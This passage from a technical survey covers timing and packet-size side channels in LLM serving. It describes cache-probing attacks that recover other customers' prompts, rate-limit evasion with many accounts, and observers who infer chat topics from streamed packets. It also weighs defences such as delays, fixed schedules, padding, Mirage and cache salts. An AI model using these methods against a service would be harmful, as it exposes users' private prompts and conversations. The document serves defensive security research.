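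The formula for the empty window explains the difference. At 2.27 other requests a second, spacing 51 requests by 5 ms extends the window to about 270 ms, and the probability that no other request interrupts it falls to 54%. With 19 requests, the window is only about 110 ms and the probability is 78%. Many interruptions were harmless, so the attack worked more often than these probabilities suggest.

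When nobody else is using the server, $\lambda$ is zero and a window of any length is certain to be empty. On an idle server with an RTX PRO 6000 chip, the attack had an advantage of 1.00 even when its requests were up to 30 ms apart. Pacing therefore relies on other users' traffic to disrupt the attack, and an attacker can wait until there is none. Pacing each account separately is weaker still, because requests from different accounts can arrive together.

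### Many accounts and ordinary batch jobs

Under a per-account limit, the number of requests an attacker can send grows with the number of accounts they control. With ten accounts at 60 requests a minute, they can send 3,000 requests in five minutes. To keep an attacker with 100 accounts to 300 requests in that time, the operator would have to limit each account to three requests every five minutes, which few honest users would accept. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can reuse the same accounts for every probe, so the cost of the accounts is fixed. They didn't test a service that tries to link accounts, so they don't show how many an attacker could keep open in practice.

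Providers can make the extra requests expensive. OpenAI raises an organisation's limits as its total purchases grow. Under such a system, an attacker with many new accounts gets only the lowest limit on each, and has to spend money on each account to raise its limit. A relay that gives every new customer the same generous limit doesn't impose this expense.

An operator who tries to detect attacks instead of limiting everyone may block honest customers, because both attackers and honest customers may send bursts of long prompts that each ask for one token of output. For example, a company that sorts documents into categories may submit them in batches and ask for a one-token label. Sun and Xiao argue that an attacker can imitate such a job and put the text they want to test into one of the documents. A rule based only on timing, lengths and account details would then refuse the honest company's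 jobs as often as the attacker's.

In a test of part of this disguise with 4,096-token texts, giving the attack's requests the output lengths of real traffic left the attack's advantage at 1.000, and giving them realistic input lengths reduced it to between 0.88 and 0.92. The argument holds only if the attacker has honest customers to imitate and knows what their traffic looks like. A chat service whose users type their questions may have no customers who send 50 requests in a tenth of a second, in which case it can refuse such bursts without harming honest customers.

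Services with both kinds of customer could treat them separately. OpenAI has a batch service for work that doesn't need immediate answers, with a separate limit on queued tokens. An operator who moves document sorting to a service like this can set a stricter burst limit for everything else. That limit would still delay companies that need many answers immediately. At 10 requests a minute, sorting 1,000 documents would take 100 minutes, although someone who reads each answer before asking the next question would barely be affected. Software agents that call a model many times for one task would also quickly reach the limit.

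### Combining a rate limit with a random delay

A random delay increases the number of requests needed to test each candidate, so it makes a given rate limit more effective. Suppose the timing gap is 116.8 ms and the service adds exponential delays averaging 500 ms. A prober who looks for the earliest response then needs about 13 measurements to detect a cached text 95% of the time, as calculated earlier. An account limited to 60 requests a minute can send 300 in five minutes, enough to test about 23 candidates. Without the delay, one measurement would usually be enough, and the same account could test 300.

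The calculation assumes the 13 measurements are independent, which requires the victim to put the text back in the cache before each one. The attacker may also need to clear the cache each time. If clearing it takes 15 requests, as it did for Song and colleagues, testing one candidate takes 208 requests, and the account can test only one candidate in five minutes.

However, the attacker doesn't have to test each candidate thoroughly. Suppose there are 300 equally likely candidates and exactly one is in the cache. Testing 23 of them 13 times each finds the right one with a probability of about 7%. Testing all 300 once each finds it with a probability of 21%, because an exponential delay is shorter than the gap 21% of the time. (This again ignores natural noise.) Judging the combination by the figure of 23 candidates therefore overstates its strength by a factor of about three. Testing each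 candidate only once also avoids cache pollution, since no probe is repeated.

Lowering the rate limit can improve protection and inconvenience users less than lengthening the delay. At 10 requests a minute, the prober can test only 50 of the 300 candidates, and the probability of success falls from 21% to 3.5%. To get the same reduction with the original limit, the operator would have to increase the average delay from 500 ms to about 3.3 seconds. Most chat users would much prefer the lower limit.

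If the prober has only one candidate, though, the probability of detecting it remains 21% under the lower limit. It can be higher if the prober can send listener requests. With eight listeners on each side of the probe and a shift equal to the timing gap, Sun and Xiao's formula for exponential delays gives an advantage of at least 0.61. With two on each side, the guaranteed advantage is 0.21, the same as from the probe's own response. An operator who relies on random delays should therefore limit bursts to a few requests, as well as limiting the average rate, and should count requests from linked accounts together where possible.

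## Delays in streamed responses watched from the network

A network observer learns from requests that the victim sends, so a rate limit can't restrict the attack without also restricting the victim. Random delays change the timing the observer sees, but one streamed answer contains many pauses, which the observer can combine without waiting for another conversation. Delays also leave packet sizes unchanged, and on many services the observer can learn more from the sizes than from the timing.

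### What a rate limit can still restrict

The observer needs to query the service only to collect training examples. Carlini and Nasr, who published the first timing attack of this kind in October 2024, used 100 training queries per prompt on open-source systems and 250 per prompt on OpenAI's models. Distinguishing two prompts took at most 500 training queries, or about eight minutes at 60 requests a minute. For *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or collected up to 21,716 responses from each model, which would take about six hours at that rate.

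Training data can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and repeated their attack over the following month. It kept working on Claude 3 but gradually became less accurate on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-3.5, its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. A rate limit could therefore help if it made the training examples take longer to collect than they stayed useful. A limit of 720 requests a day would stretch McDonald and Bar Or's data collection to a month, but an attacker with ten accounts could still finish in three days.

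A rate limit applies when an attacker can make the victim's device send requests. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a research tool whose developer controls part of each prompt but can't see the user's text or the answer. In their test, the user's text was one of 1,000 known questions, and the attacker combined it with 100 different instructions, one of which was to answer like a pirate. The combined timings of the 100 answers identified the question every time. A limit of 60 requests a minute would still let the attacker send all 100 requests in less than two minutes.

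### Identifying a conversation from its pauses

Carlini and Nasr first tested whether an observer could distinguish two known prompts, a request for 50 random numbers and a request for the first 50 numbers in order. They limited answers to 150 tokens so that the length wouldn't reveal the prompt. On open-source systems that used speculative decoding or similar shortcuts, the observer was right almost every time.

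Another test used conversations about either medical advice or coding, with ChatGPT playing the user. After eight replies from the simulated user, the observer identified the topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on which shortcut the system used. The observer was less accurate after a single answer, as expected if each answer adds evidence.

Commercial services revealed less about topics. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier that used both packet times and sizes distinguished medical from coding questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o. Given ten possible languages, it identified the answer's language about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

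Known prompts were easier to identify. The observer distinguished the two number prompts with 94.7% accuracy on GPT-3.5, but with only 60% at first on Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the pauses between packets no longer matched the pauses between tokens. But each token came in its own wrapper of roughly 150 bytes, so the observer could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. After Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouping, accuracy rose to 100%.

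### Averaging within one answer

Suppose a model's pauses between tokens average 30 ms on one topic and 33 ms on another. Carlini and Nasr measured a similar difference, about 10%, between easy and hard prompts on an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. The service adds a random delay of between 0 and 40 ms to each pause (standard deviation 11.5 ms). Ignoring other noise, a single pause gives the observer an advantage of at most 0.075 (3 ms divided by 40 ms). Averaging the 149 pauses in a 150-token answer raises the advantage to 0.89.

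The random delays add about 3 seconds to an answer that otherwise takes about 4.5 seconds. To limit the averaging observer's advantage to 0.1, the service would have to lengthen each pause by about 250 ms on average, which would add 38 seconds to the answer.

A service could instead hold each token for a random time of up to 40 ms after generating it, so that the delays don't accumulate. Honest users would barely notice these delays, but the delays would hardly hide the speed of the answer, because they can change the time from the first token to the last by at most 40 ms, while the answers on the two topics differ by 447 ms.

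An observer can also use differences that cancel out in the average. Suppose the expected pause before token $i$ differs by $\delta_i$ between two prompts, and each pause has independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible advantage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

Two answers can take the same total time even if their pauses differ by 10 ms at each of 149 positions, because some pauses are longer and others shorter. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 ms would still leave an observer with an advantage of about 0.46. To get this advantage, the observer has to know the pattern of pauses in advance, which is more realistic for a specific prompt than for a broad topic.

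Delaying the whole answer by the same amount, as Yan and Zhang recommend against probers, doesn't change any of these pauses, so a network observer still gets the same evidence. To stop both attacks, a service has to change the pauses as well as the time to first token.

### The nearest test of random delays

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have added random delays to individual tokens and measured what an observer could still learn. McDonald and Bar Or say that injecting delays gives weaker protection than a constant sending rate but has less overhead, though they don't test it. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest studying randomised delays in future work.

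The closest experiment is in the current version of *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, which first appeared in 2024 as *Privacy Risks of Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away. Their classifier used only the pauses between packets and was right 14.4% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. When they simulated a heavily loaded server by drawing generation times from a skewed distribution, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

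Added delays might have a similar effect, but the result probably overstates how well they would work. The classifier lost accuracy partly because it was trained on traffic from a quiet server and tested on traffic from a busy one. If a service always added random delays, the attacker's training examples would contain them too. Averaging within an answer also tends to cancel independent delays, but it doesn't correct for the slowdown of a whole answer that heavy load can cause.

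An observer using packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time, with or without the simulated load. Load delays a packet but doesn't change how many tokens it contains.

### Sending tokens on a fixed schedule

Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate instead of adding random delays. The service chooses a time interval and sends exactly one message per interval. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and keeps the rest for later.

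Shortening the interval between messages reduces the added latency but uses more bandwidth. Carlini and Nasr found that sending one message every 10 ms added almost no latency but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. For example, a service whose model generates a token every 40 ms would send three empty messages for each one that carried a token. With one message every 80 ms, at least 90% of messages carried a token and the extra traffic was below 10%, but the added latency was 4 to 13 ms per token.

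The delay and the number of empty messages depend on how fast the model generates tokens, so operators should recalculate both for their own model. Pouryousef and colleagues measured median pauses of about 19 to 52 ms between response packets for ten open models. If a model generates a token every 30 ms and the service sends one every 80 ms, each token adds another 50 ms of delay. A 150-token answer would then take 12 seconds to send, compared with 4.5 seconds to generate. A 40 ms interval would reduce the sending time to 6 seconds, but the service would send more empty messages.

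This is still much less than the 38 seconds of random delay in the earlier example, and it gives stronger protection. Random delays leave the average pauses different, so an attacker can still recover the difference by averaging. On a fixed schedule, the sending times depend only on the clock and are the same for both conversations.

Sending messages on a fixed schedule hides token timing only if the service sends one at every interval. If it skips one because no token is ready, the gap reveals a slow token. Real and empty messages must also be the same size, or an observer could tell them apart. Wei and colleagues padded every packet to 1,024 bytes, enough for a large group of tokens. This reduced their attack to guessing but made the text portion of each packet 230 times larger. A schedule that sends one token at a time could use much smaller packets, because each needs room for only the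 longest token.

The schedule also doesn't hide when the answer ends. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes attacks that use the total number of output tokens, which can reveal, for example, which category a model has assigned to a text. On three particularly vulnerable tasks, an attacker who knew the exact count succeeded 79% of the time with Gemma 2 9B and 88% with GPT-4o. A service could keep sending empty messages until the total reaches a multiple of 100, for example, so that an observer would learn only the approximate length.

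### How much packet sizes reveal

*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) distinguishes defences that change only packet sizes, such as padding, from those that change only timing, such as delays. *Whisper Leak* compares the information in packet sizes with that in timing, so its results can help estimate how much a timing-only defence could achieve.

McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that every prompt was different and caching would have less effect on the results. They recorded the size of each piece of data in the encrypted responses and the time since the previous one. They trained three classifiers, one using decision trees and two using neural networks,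 and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

McDonald and Bar Or score each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put guessing at 50%. Seventeen of the 28 language models they tested had scores above 97%. The table gives the best score of the three classifiers for five of the models.

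| Provider and model | Sizes and times | Sizes only | Times only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 99.9% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft GPT-4.1 nano | 89.5% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |

The sizes-only column shows how well these classifiers would do if a service hid all timing information. Hiding it would make no difference for Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini, but would reduce the score for Claude 3 Haiku from about 91% to 80%. Random delays hide only part of the timing information, so they would reduce the score less.

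Real surveillance would be harder than these scores suggest, because few people ask about any one sensitive topic. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well their classifier would work with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, it found at least 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. However, they had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, which is too few to measure such low false alarm rates reliably, and they advise caution about the estimate.

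Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment with six prompt categories had similar results. Their classifier identified the category correctly 67.4% of the time using only the packets sent back by the model. Removing the features that described pauses lowered this to 60.1%, although other features, such as the packet rate, still contained some timing information. Removing packet sizes instead lowered it to 59.0%. A service can't hide the size of the user's request by changing its responses, and that size alone was enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time, mainly because some categories had longer prompts.

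### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences that change more than the timing. Random padding adds text of random length to each message. Token batching sends several tokens together, which gives the observer fewer sizes and pauses to analyse. Packet injection sends fake packets at random intervals between the real ones. The results below are for GPT-4o mini. The defences worked better for most other models.

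| Defence | Provider | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Timing can't account for all of the score that remained after random padding. In the earlier experiment, timing alone gave a score of at most 82% for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, so the padded sizes probably still leaked some information. Random padding has the same weakness as random delays, because an observer can average over many padded packets from one answer. McDonald and Bar Or still judged that padding had probably reduced the risk from attacks known at the time to below a practical level.

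For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk. But batching was not always enough on real services. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six.

Packet injection comes closest to hiding timing with randomness, since the observer sees real and fake packets mixed together. It doesn't delay the user's text, but in testing it doubled or tripled the traffic. It lowered the score from timing alone by 3 to 8 percentage points for most of the eight models tested, but made almost no difference for Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

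### What providers changed

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed that packet sizes reveal the length of each token, and used those lengths to reconstruct 29% of an AI assistant's responses. Cloudflare then added random padding in 2024. McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers about *Whisper Leak* in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's and Microsoft's fixes add a field of random length to streamed messages, which changes the packet sizes but not the timing. Some other providers declined to make changes or didn't reply.

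Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites had stronger protection, combining batching with padding so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The same companies' programming interfaces for developers relied on batches of about two tokens. DeepSeek's website had no protection.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what an observer can learn from timing when padding hides the sizes. Shortcuts such as speculative decoding release tokens in groups, with a pause after each group, so an observer can count how many arrive together. On DeepSeek's website, a classifier using only these counts picked the correct topic of a conversation from ten medical topics 73% of the time, compared with 98% when it also used token lengths. With GPT-4o, using the counts alone was no better than guessing.

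Random delays would hide these groups only if the delays were long enough to mix tokens from neighbouring groups. A delay of a few milliseconds would barely hide groups that are 50 ms apart. Sending tokens on a fixed schedule would separate those in each group and remove the pattern.

An application can also undo its provider's protection. Many chat websites receive text from a provider in padded or batched packets, then send it to the user one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested one such site, which used GPT-4o and a popular web framework, and identified the medical topic from its traffic 92% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's own interface. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi can watch the connection between the site and the user, so the site's developer has to pad the packets on that connection or send them on a fixed schedule.

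## Fixed release times and cache isolation compared with random delays

A random delay doesn't remove the average difference in response time between cache hits and misses. A service can instead release hits and misses at the same times, so that their timing looks alike, or prevent one customer's requests from hitting text that another customer cached. The first approach still saves the provider computing time, but users wait as long for a hit as they would for a miss. The second gives up some of the savings and works only if the service can tell customers apart.

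### Releasing hits at the time of a miss

Gu and colleagues suggested in their audit that providers delay cache hits until they look like misses. On Addagada's A100 server, a hit took 32.8 ms and a miss 149.6 ms, so the service would have to hold the first token of a hit for another 117 ms. The user would lose the faster response, but the provider would still save 117 ms of computing because the token would wait in ordinary memory while the chip worked on other requests.

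The difficulty is choosing the release time, because some misses take longer than others. If the service held only the hits, and always until the same moment, their regularity would give them away. In 2026, Fonseca, Brezolin and Nogueira, in *Mitigação de Ataques de Canal Lateral Temporal em Sistemas de Serving*, therefore delayed misses as well. Their method divides the time after a request arrives into intervals of width $W$, starting at $T_0$, and holds each response until the end of the interval in which it becomes ready. A response that is ready at time $t$ leaves at

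$$T_0 + W\left(\left\lfloor \frac{t-T_0}{W} \right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The intervals have to be wide enough for hits and misses to fall into the same one. Suppose hits take 150 ms on average and misses 195 ms, with bell-curve noise of 30 ms, as in an earlier example. With intervals of 200 ms, 43% of misses but only 5% of hits run over into the second interval, so an attacker still has an advantage of 0.39, compared with 0.55 without a defence. With intervals of 300 ms, only about one miss in 4,000 runs over. Users then wait an extra 150 ms for a hit and 105 ms for a miss. A random delay of up to 200 ms adds about as much, 100 ms on average, but leaves an advantage of 0.22 that grows with repeated measurements.

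Fonseca and colleagues tested their defence against Song and colleagues' attack on hidden instructions. The attack tried up to 80 candidates for each of 500 tokens. Without the defence, it recovered 51.0% of the tokens from a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 78.0% from one with 3 billion. Fonseca and colleagues tested the defence only on the larger model, where it reduced recovery to 0.0%.

The attacker made no false identifications either, so they answered "not cached" every time, even though the defence masked 9,872 cache hits. An attacker with too strict a threshold would get the same result, so the test doesn't rule out a smaller difference that a better attacker could find. Fonseca and colleagues don't report the width of their intervals. They leave measuring the effect on users' waiting times and testing with other traffic to future work.

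### How Mirage decides when to delay

Delaying every response is wasteful if nobody is attacking. Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, delays responses only when somebody seems to be guessing unknown text. Recovering the text usually takes many guesses that share a known beginning, such as the same form filled in with one patient's name after another, whereas an honest patient fills in the form once.

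The operator first decides which prompt beginnings are sensitive. Requests with a public beginning always go out without delay. For each sensitive beginning, Mirage keeps a score $S$. When a request arrives $t$ seconds after the previous one, Mirage updates the score to

$$0.995^{\,t}\,S + n$$

where $n$ is 1 if the rest of the prompt is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier request exactly. With the default settings, responses go out normally while the score is at most 1. The first new continuation therefore passes without delay, but a second one soon afterwards raises the score to nearly 2, and Mirage locks that beginning. A score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall to 1, and a new guess at that point would trigger the lock again. Clearing the cache doesn't help the attacker, because Mirage stores the scores separately.

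While the beginning of a prompt is locked, Mirage delays both hits and misses to a target time. It uses recent misses to estimate how long a prompt of that length usually takes, adds enough time to cover 97% of them, then adds a 20% safety margin and up to 10 ms of random variation. If the first token is ready early, Mirage holds it until the target time and delays every later token by the same amount to avoid a revealing burst of tokens.

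Yan and Zhang also tried drawing the target at random from the measured times of recent misses. This reduced the average delay from 35 ms to 10 ms but leaked more information. An attacker who measured a hit and a miss 20 times each could rank them correctly 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the default method and 50% for guessing. The misses in the attack processed the whole prompt and were slower than typical recent misses, so some delayed hits still came back too early.

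Attacks such as PromptPeek use the order of responses to detect cache hits. As the last part of its defence, Mirage collects the responses that share a locked beginning, waits until no more have arrived for a short time, and releases them in random order.

### Mirage's tests and costs

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three attacks, using 500 invented medical consultations. Two of the attacks rely on response times. Song and colleagues' attack tries to recover the next token, and Zheng and colleagues' attack tries to recover a patient's name and condition. The third, OptiLeak (Wang and colleagues, 2026), recovers tokens from the order of responses. The table gives success rates for the two larger of the three models tested.

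| Attack | Model | No defence | Mirage | Separate caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | DeepSeek, 14B | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 33.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek, 14B | 59.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 34.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| OptiLeak | DeepSeek, 14B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiLeak | Llama 3, 8B | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

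Mirage therefore stops these attacks about as well as giving every customer a separate cache. But all three attacks need many guesses. An attacker who only wants to know whether somebody has uploaded a particular document needs one guess, and Mirage does not delay the first. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that early probes leak information, and offer a stricter setting that delays those too. On the Llama model, this setting raises the wait for every cached sensitive request from about 150 ms to 417 ms. With the default setting, honest first-time visitors still wait 150 ms, and only requests with a locked beginning take 418 ms.

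Honest users can trigger the lock too. When Mirage kept one score for all users of a sensitive beginning, it delayed 93% of honest requests whose continuations differed, and the typical wait rose from 25 to 87 ms. In a simulation with a separate score for each user, it delayed none of these requests. But an attacker with ten verified accounts would then get ten undelayed guesses unless the operator linked the accounts.

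On a busy server, Mirage's main advantage over separate caches is that the chip doesn't have to process the same text again for every customer. Yan and Zhang measured the median time to first token with 64 customers whose prompts began with the same sensitive text.

| Defence | 8 requests a second | 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |

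They also tested attackers who know how Mirage works. One attacker recorded the times of 16 tokens per answer. On the undefended Llama model, a classifier using the whole record ranked hits against misses correctly 99% of the time. With Mirage, this fell to 56%. On the DeepSeek model with Mirage, it was 60% using the whole record and 63% using only the pauses between tokens, which is still somewhat better than guessing.

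Another attacker waited for the score to fall before each new guess. This attacker found the right candidate 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for guessing, assuming that the score returned to zero every time, the victim's text never left the cache, and the attacker's own probes didn't pollute the cache. Yan and Zhang consider this scenario unrealistic because the text would probably leave the cache during the waits. That is a reasonable assumption for a form that a patient submits once, but a less safe one for the hidden instructions of a popular application, which its users keep in the cache all day.

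### What listeners can still detect

Delaying the response to a cache hit hides the hit from an attacker who times only the probe, but listener requests can still detect that the chip finished the probe early. Sun and Xiao assumed that the probe's own response looked exactly like a miss, which is the best this defence could achieve. The listeners still gave the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 from one probe on vLLM and SGLang.

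Mirage's good results on a busy server come from the same effect. Waits stayed near 611 ms because each cache hit freed the chip for the requests behind it, and an attacker's listeners could be among those requests. Sun and Xiao don't list Mirage among the defences they evaluate, and Yan and Zhang didn't test it with listeners that contain unrelated text. However, its design suggests that the attack would work, because Mirage groups only responses that share a locked beginning. It would send the responses to listeners made of random text as soon as they were ready.

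If every request to a service starts with the same instructions, the operator could treat those instructions as one sensitive prefix, which would put the listeners in the same group as the probe. However, the operator normally releases a group's responses only once the last one is ready. A cache hit makes the last response ready sooner, so the group's release time might still reveal the hit.

Fixed intervals can make the signal larger. Sun and Xiao point out, without testing it, that an attacker who knows when the engine's steps end can time a listener to become ready just after an interval ends if the probe misses. If the probe hits, the listener is ready just before the interval ends and leaves a whole interval sooner. With 300 ms intervals, a 69 ms shift would appear as a 300 ms difference.

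Hiding only the probe's timing may be enough on a service where listeners reveal nothing, as in the tests of three commercial models described earlier.

### Why a visible saving is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove a limit on how well a service can hide cache hits from attackers while still giving honest users faster answers. The limit exists because an honest user who notices a faster answer has the same information as an attacker.

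Suppose that no customer within the rate limits can detect whether another customer's text is cached with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that $k$ other customers have sent a text that a particular user is about to send. The theorem limits how much their copies can change anything the user sees. For example, the probability that the first token arrives within some time $t$ can rise by at most

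$$P(\text{arrives within } t \mid \text{text shared}) - P(\text{arrives within } t \mid \text{not shared}) \le k\varepsilon$$

The proof replaces the text in the other customers' requests with random text, one customer at a time. Each replacement can change what the user sees by at most $\varepsilon$, since a larger change would let the user detect that customer's text too easily. After $k$ replacements, no other customer's request contains the original text, and the total change is at most $k\varepsilon$.

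If one other customer has sent the text and the operator allows an advantage of 0.1, sharing can therefore help at most 10% of the user's requests meet any given deadline that they would otherwise miss. If the allowed advantage is zero, users gain nothing from one another's text, and only the provider can keep the savings. The limit is much looser for popular text. With ten other customers and an advantage of 0.1, $k\varepsilon$ reaches 1 and the limit has no effect. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sharing popular text, but it doesn't show how to do so safely.

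This limit also applies to Mirage. By default, it gives a first visitor the full benefit of the cache, so an attacker's first probe can reveal a hit. The theorem covers only customers within the rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the savings to larger customers without revealing them to everyone else.

### Release schedules that cover every response

A defence against listeners has to control the timing of all responses, including those that didn't use the cached text. In 2010, Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed a general method in *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels*. The system predicts when each output will be ready, using only public information and its record of earlier mispredictions, and releases the output at the predicted time. If the output isn't ready by then, the system switches to a slower schedule, and an observer learns something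 only from these mispredictions.

The original analysis limits how many bits leak over a long period, but a cache attacker may need only one. Sun and Xiao therefore derive a limit for a single probe:

$$\text{advantage} \le P(\text{misprediction} \mid \text{hit}) + P(\text{misprediction} \mid \text{miss})$$

They applied the method to recordings of their own attack, using a predictor that knew how the attacker had arranged the requests. At the most cautious setting, the advantage was at most 0.074 for a 1,024-token text and 0.028 for a 4,096-token text, with 95% confidence. Responses after a hit arrived 10 to 12 ms later on average than they would have with separate caches, so users would still be slightly better off without sharing. Exponential delays would be much longer, as they would have to average at least 2.6 seconds for the 1,024-token text.

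Bursts designed to exploit the engine's steps were harder to hide. For a hit on 16 tokens, the limit was still 0.17 when responses came 167 ms later than with separate caches, and for one on 256 tokens it was 0.32 at 298 ms. On a busy server, the limit reached 0.1 in only two of eight tests, with extra waits of 554 and 564 ms. (These are upper limits, so a real attacker might learn less.)

Sun and Xiao also prove that a single server could, in principle, leak nothing. The service would simulate its own scheduler as if no customer could reuse another's cached text. The real engine would still skip work whose results were cached, but it would hold all output until the simulated release times. The provider would save energy during the waits, but it couldn't use that time to answer customers sooner.

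The service doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it must add a safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. In a test that reproduced the model's main calculations, steps ran faster after the chip had been idle. This revealed hits with an advantage of 0.98 with no margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin hid them in one run but not in another with a different calibration. The margins also add up whether or not a hit occurs. Sun and Xiao estimate that, on a fully loaded server, the margins could cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

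### Cache salts

A cache salt removes the hit instead of hiding it. Serving software identifies each block of cached text by a key calculated from its tokens and the key of the block before. Addagada's KVGov includes the customer's salt $\sigma$ when it calculates the first key:

$$h_0 = H(\sigma,\ \text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{block}_j)$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from a different input. Because each key depends on the one before, changing the first key changes all the others. Two customers who send identical prompts therefore get different keys. Each can reuse their own cached text but can't hit the other's, so there is no such hit for the probe or any listener to detect. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds per request.

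The main drawback of separate caches is that the service has to process the same text again for each customer who sends it. How much this matters depends on how much text customers' requests share. According to *CacheSolidarity*, up to 30% of requests in several collections of real conversations share a beginning with another user's request, while 9% to 60% share one with an earlier request from the same user. In Yan and Zhang's tests on prompts with a common public beginning, separate caches raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on the DeepSeek model at moderate load. The provider pays for the extra computing, and every customer waits longer when the server is nearly full.

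Much of this cost comes from beginnings that aren't secret, such as the instructions an application gives the model in every conversation. Addagada therefore proposes adding the salt only at the block where customers' prompts diverge. For a 2,119-token prompt whose first 2,000 tokens are common to everyone, the server would process only the last 119 tokens again. Addagada estimates that this would take 41.2 ms, compared with 149.6 ms for the whole prompt and 32.8 ms for a complete hit, so it would keep

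$$\frac{149.6 - 41.2}{149.6 - 32.8} \approx 93\%$$

of the time saved by full sharing. If only the first 1,500 tokens are common, the figure falls to 63%. These are estimates from measurements of ordinary hits and misses, not a test of the method. vLLM's existing salt option covers the whole prompt, so the method would also need a change to the software.

This compromise is suitable only when the common beginning is public, because an attacker could try to recover any confidential instructions it contained. Even with a public beginning, as Sun and Xiao point out, an attacker could find out that somebody had recently used it. That might be sensitive if it belonged to a clinic for a particular disease. The operator also has to know where the private text begins, because a boundary placed too late would leave some of it exposed.

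Developers who can't change the serving software can isolate users in a similar way by starting each user's prompts with a different random identifier, provided that users can't choose or change it. This works because two prompts share cached blocks only up to the point where they first differ. In an example from Addagada, two prompts that differ at token 1,990 share about 124 of 125 blocks, while two that differ at token 5 share none.

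Salts don't work for semantic caches, which don't rely on identical keys, so an operator has to give each customer a separate collection of stored questions. Yan and Zhang also adapted Mirage to delay responses when somebody asks about many different subjects in quick succession. This reduced an attacker's success rate at identifying which of 40 medical topics was in the cache from between 54% and 62% to between 1% and 3%, about the same as guessing.

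### Customers who share an account

Giving each account its own salt doesn't separate people whose requests arrive through the same account, such as the OpenRouter customers whom Fahey found sharing caches. OpenRouter sent their requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them as a single customer.

When Fahey's test accounts on OpenRouter used their own provider keys, the cache sharing stopped at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. This shows that the shared credentials caused it, not the relay's handling of requests. OpenRouter's customers can protect themselves by using their own keys, but they then need an account with each provider and lose some of the convenience of a relay.

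It would be better for the relay to send an identifier for each customer and for the provider to include it in the cache keys. The identifier must prevent customers from sharing cache entries. OpenAI lets customers attach a cache key to a request, but Fahey notes that this only influences which server handles the request. Two customers with different keys may still reach the same server and share its cache.

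Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows where the cache boundary should be pass that information to the serving software. A relay's operator knows its customers, and a law firm knows which of its teams must not see each other's cases. Narrower boundaries protect more people from one another but reduce cache reuse further, so a firm that separates its teams pays to process the same document once for each team.

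### Sharing only some of the cache

Selective sharing is meant to keep most of the benefit of a shared cache by isolating only text that seems risky. SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps new text private until a detector classifies it as not sensitive. In Yan and Zhang's tests, the detector's mistakes let Song and colleagues' attack recover up to 2.0% of tokens from a small model, compared with 6.2% without a defence. When many customers' prompts began with the same sensitive text on a busy server, SafeKV was almost as slow as separate caches, at 1,777 ms compared with 1,858 ms.

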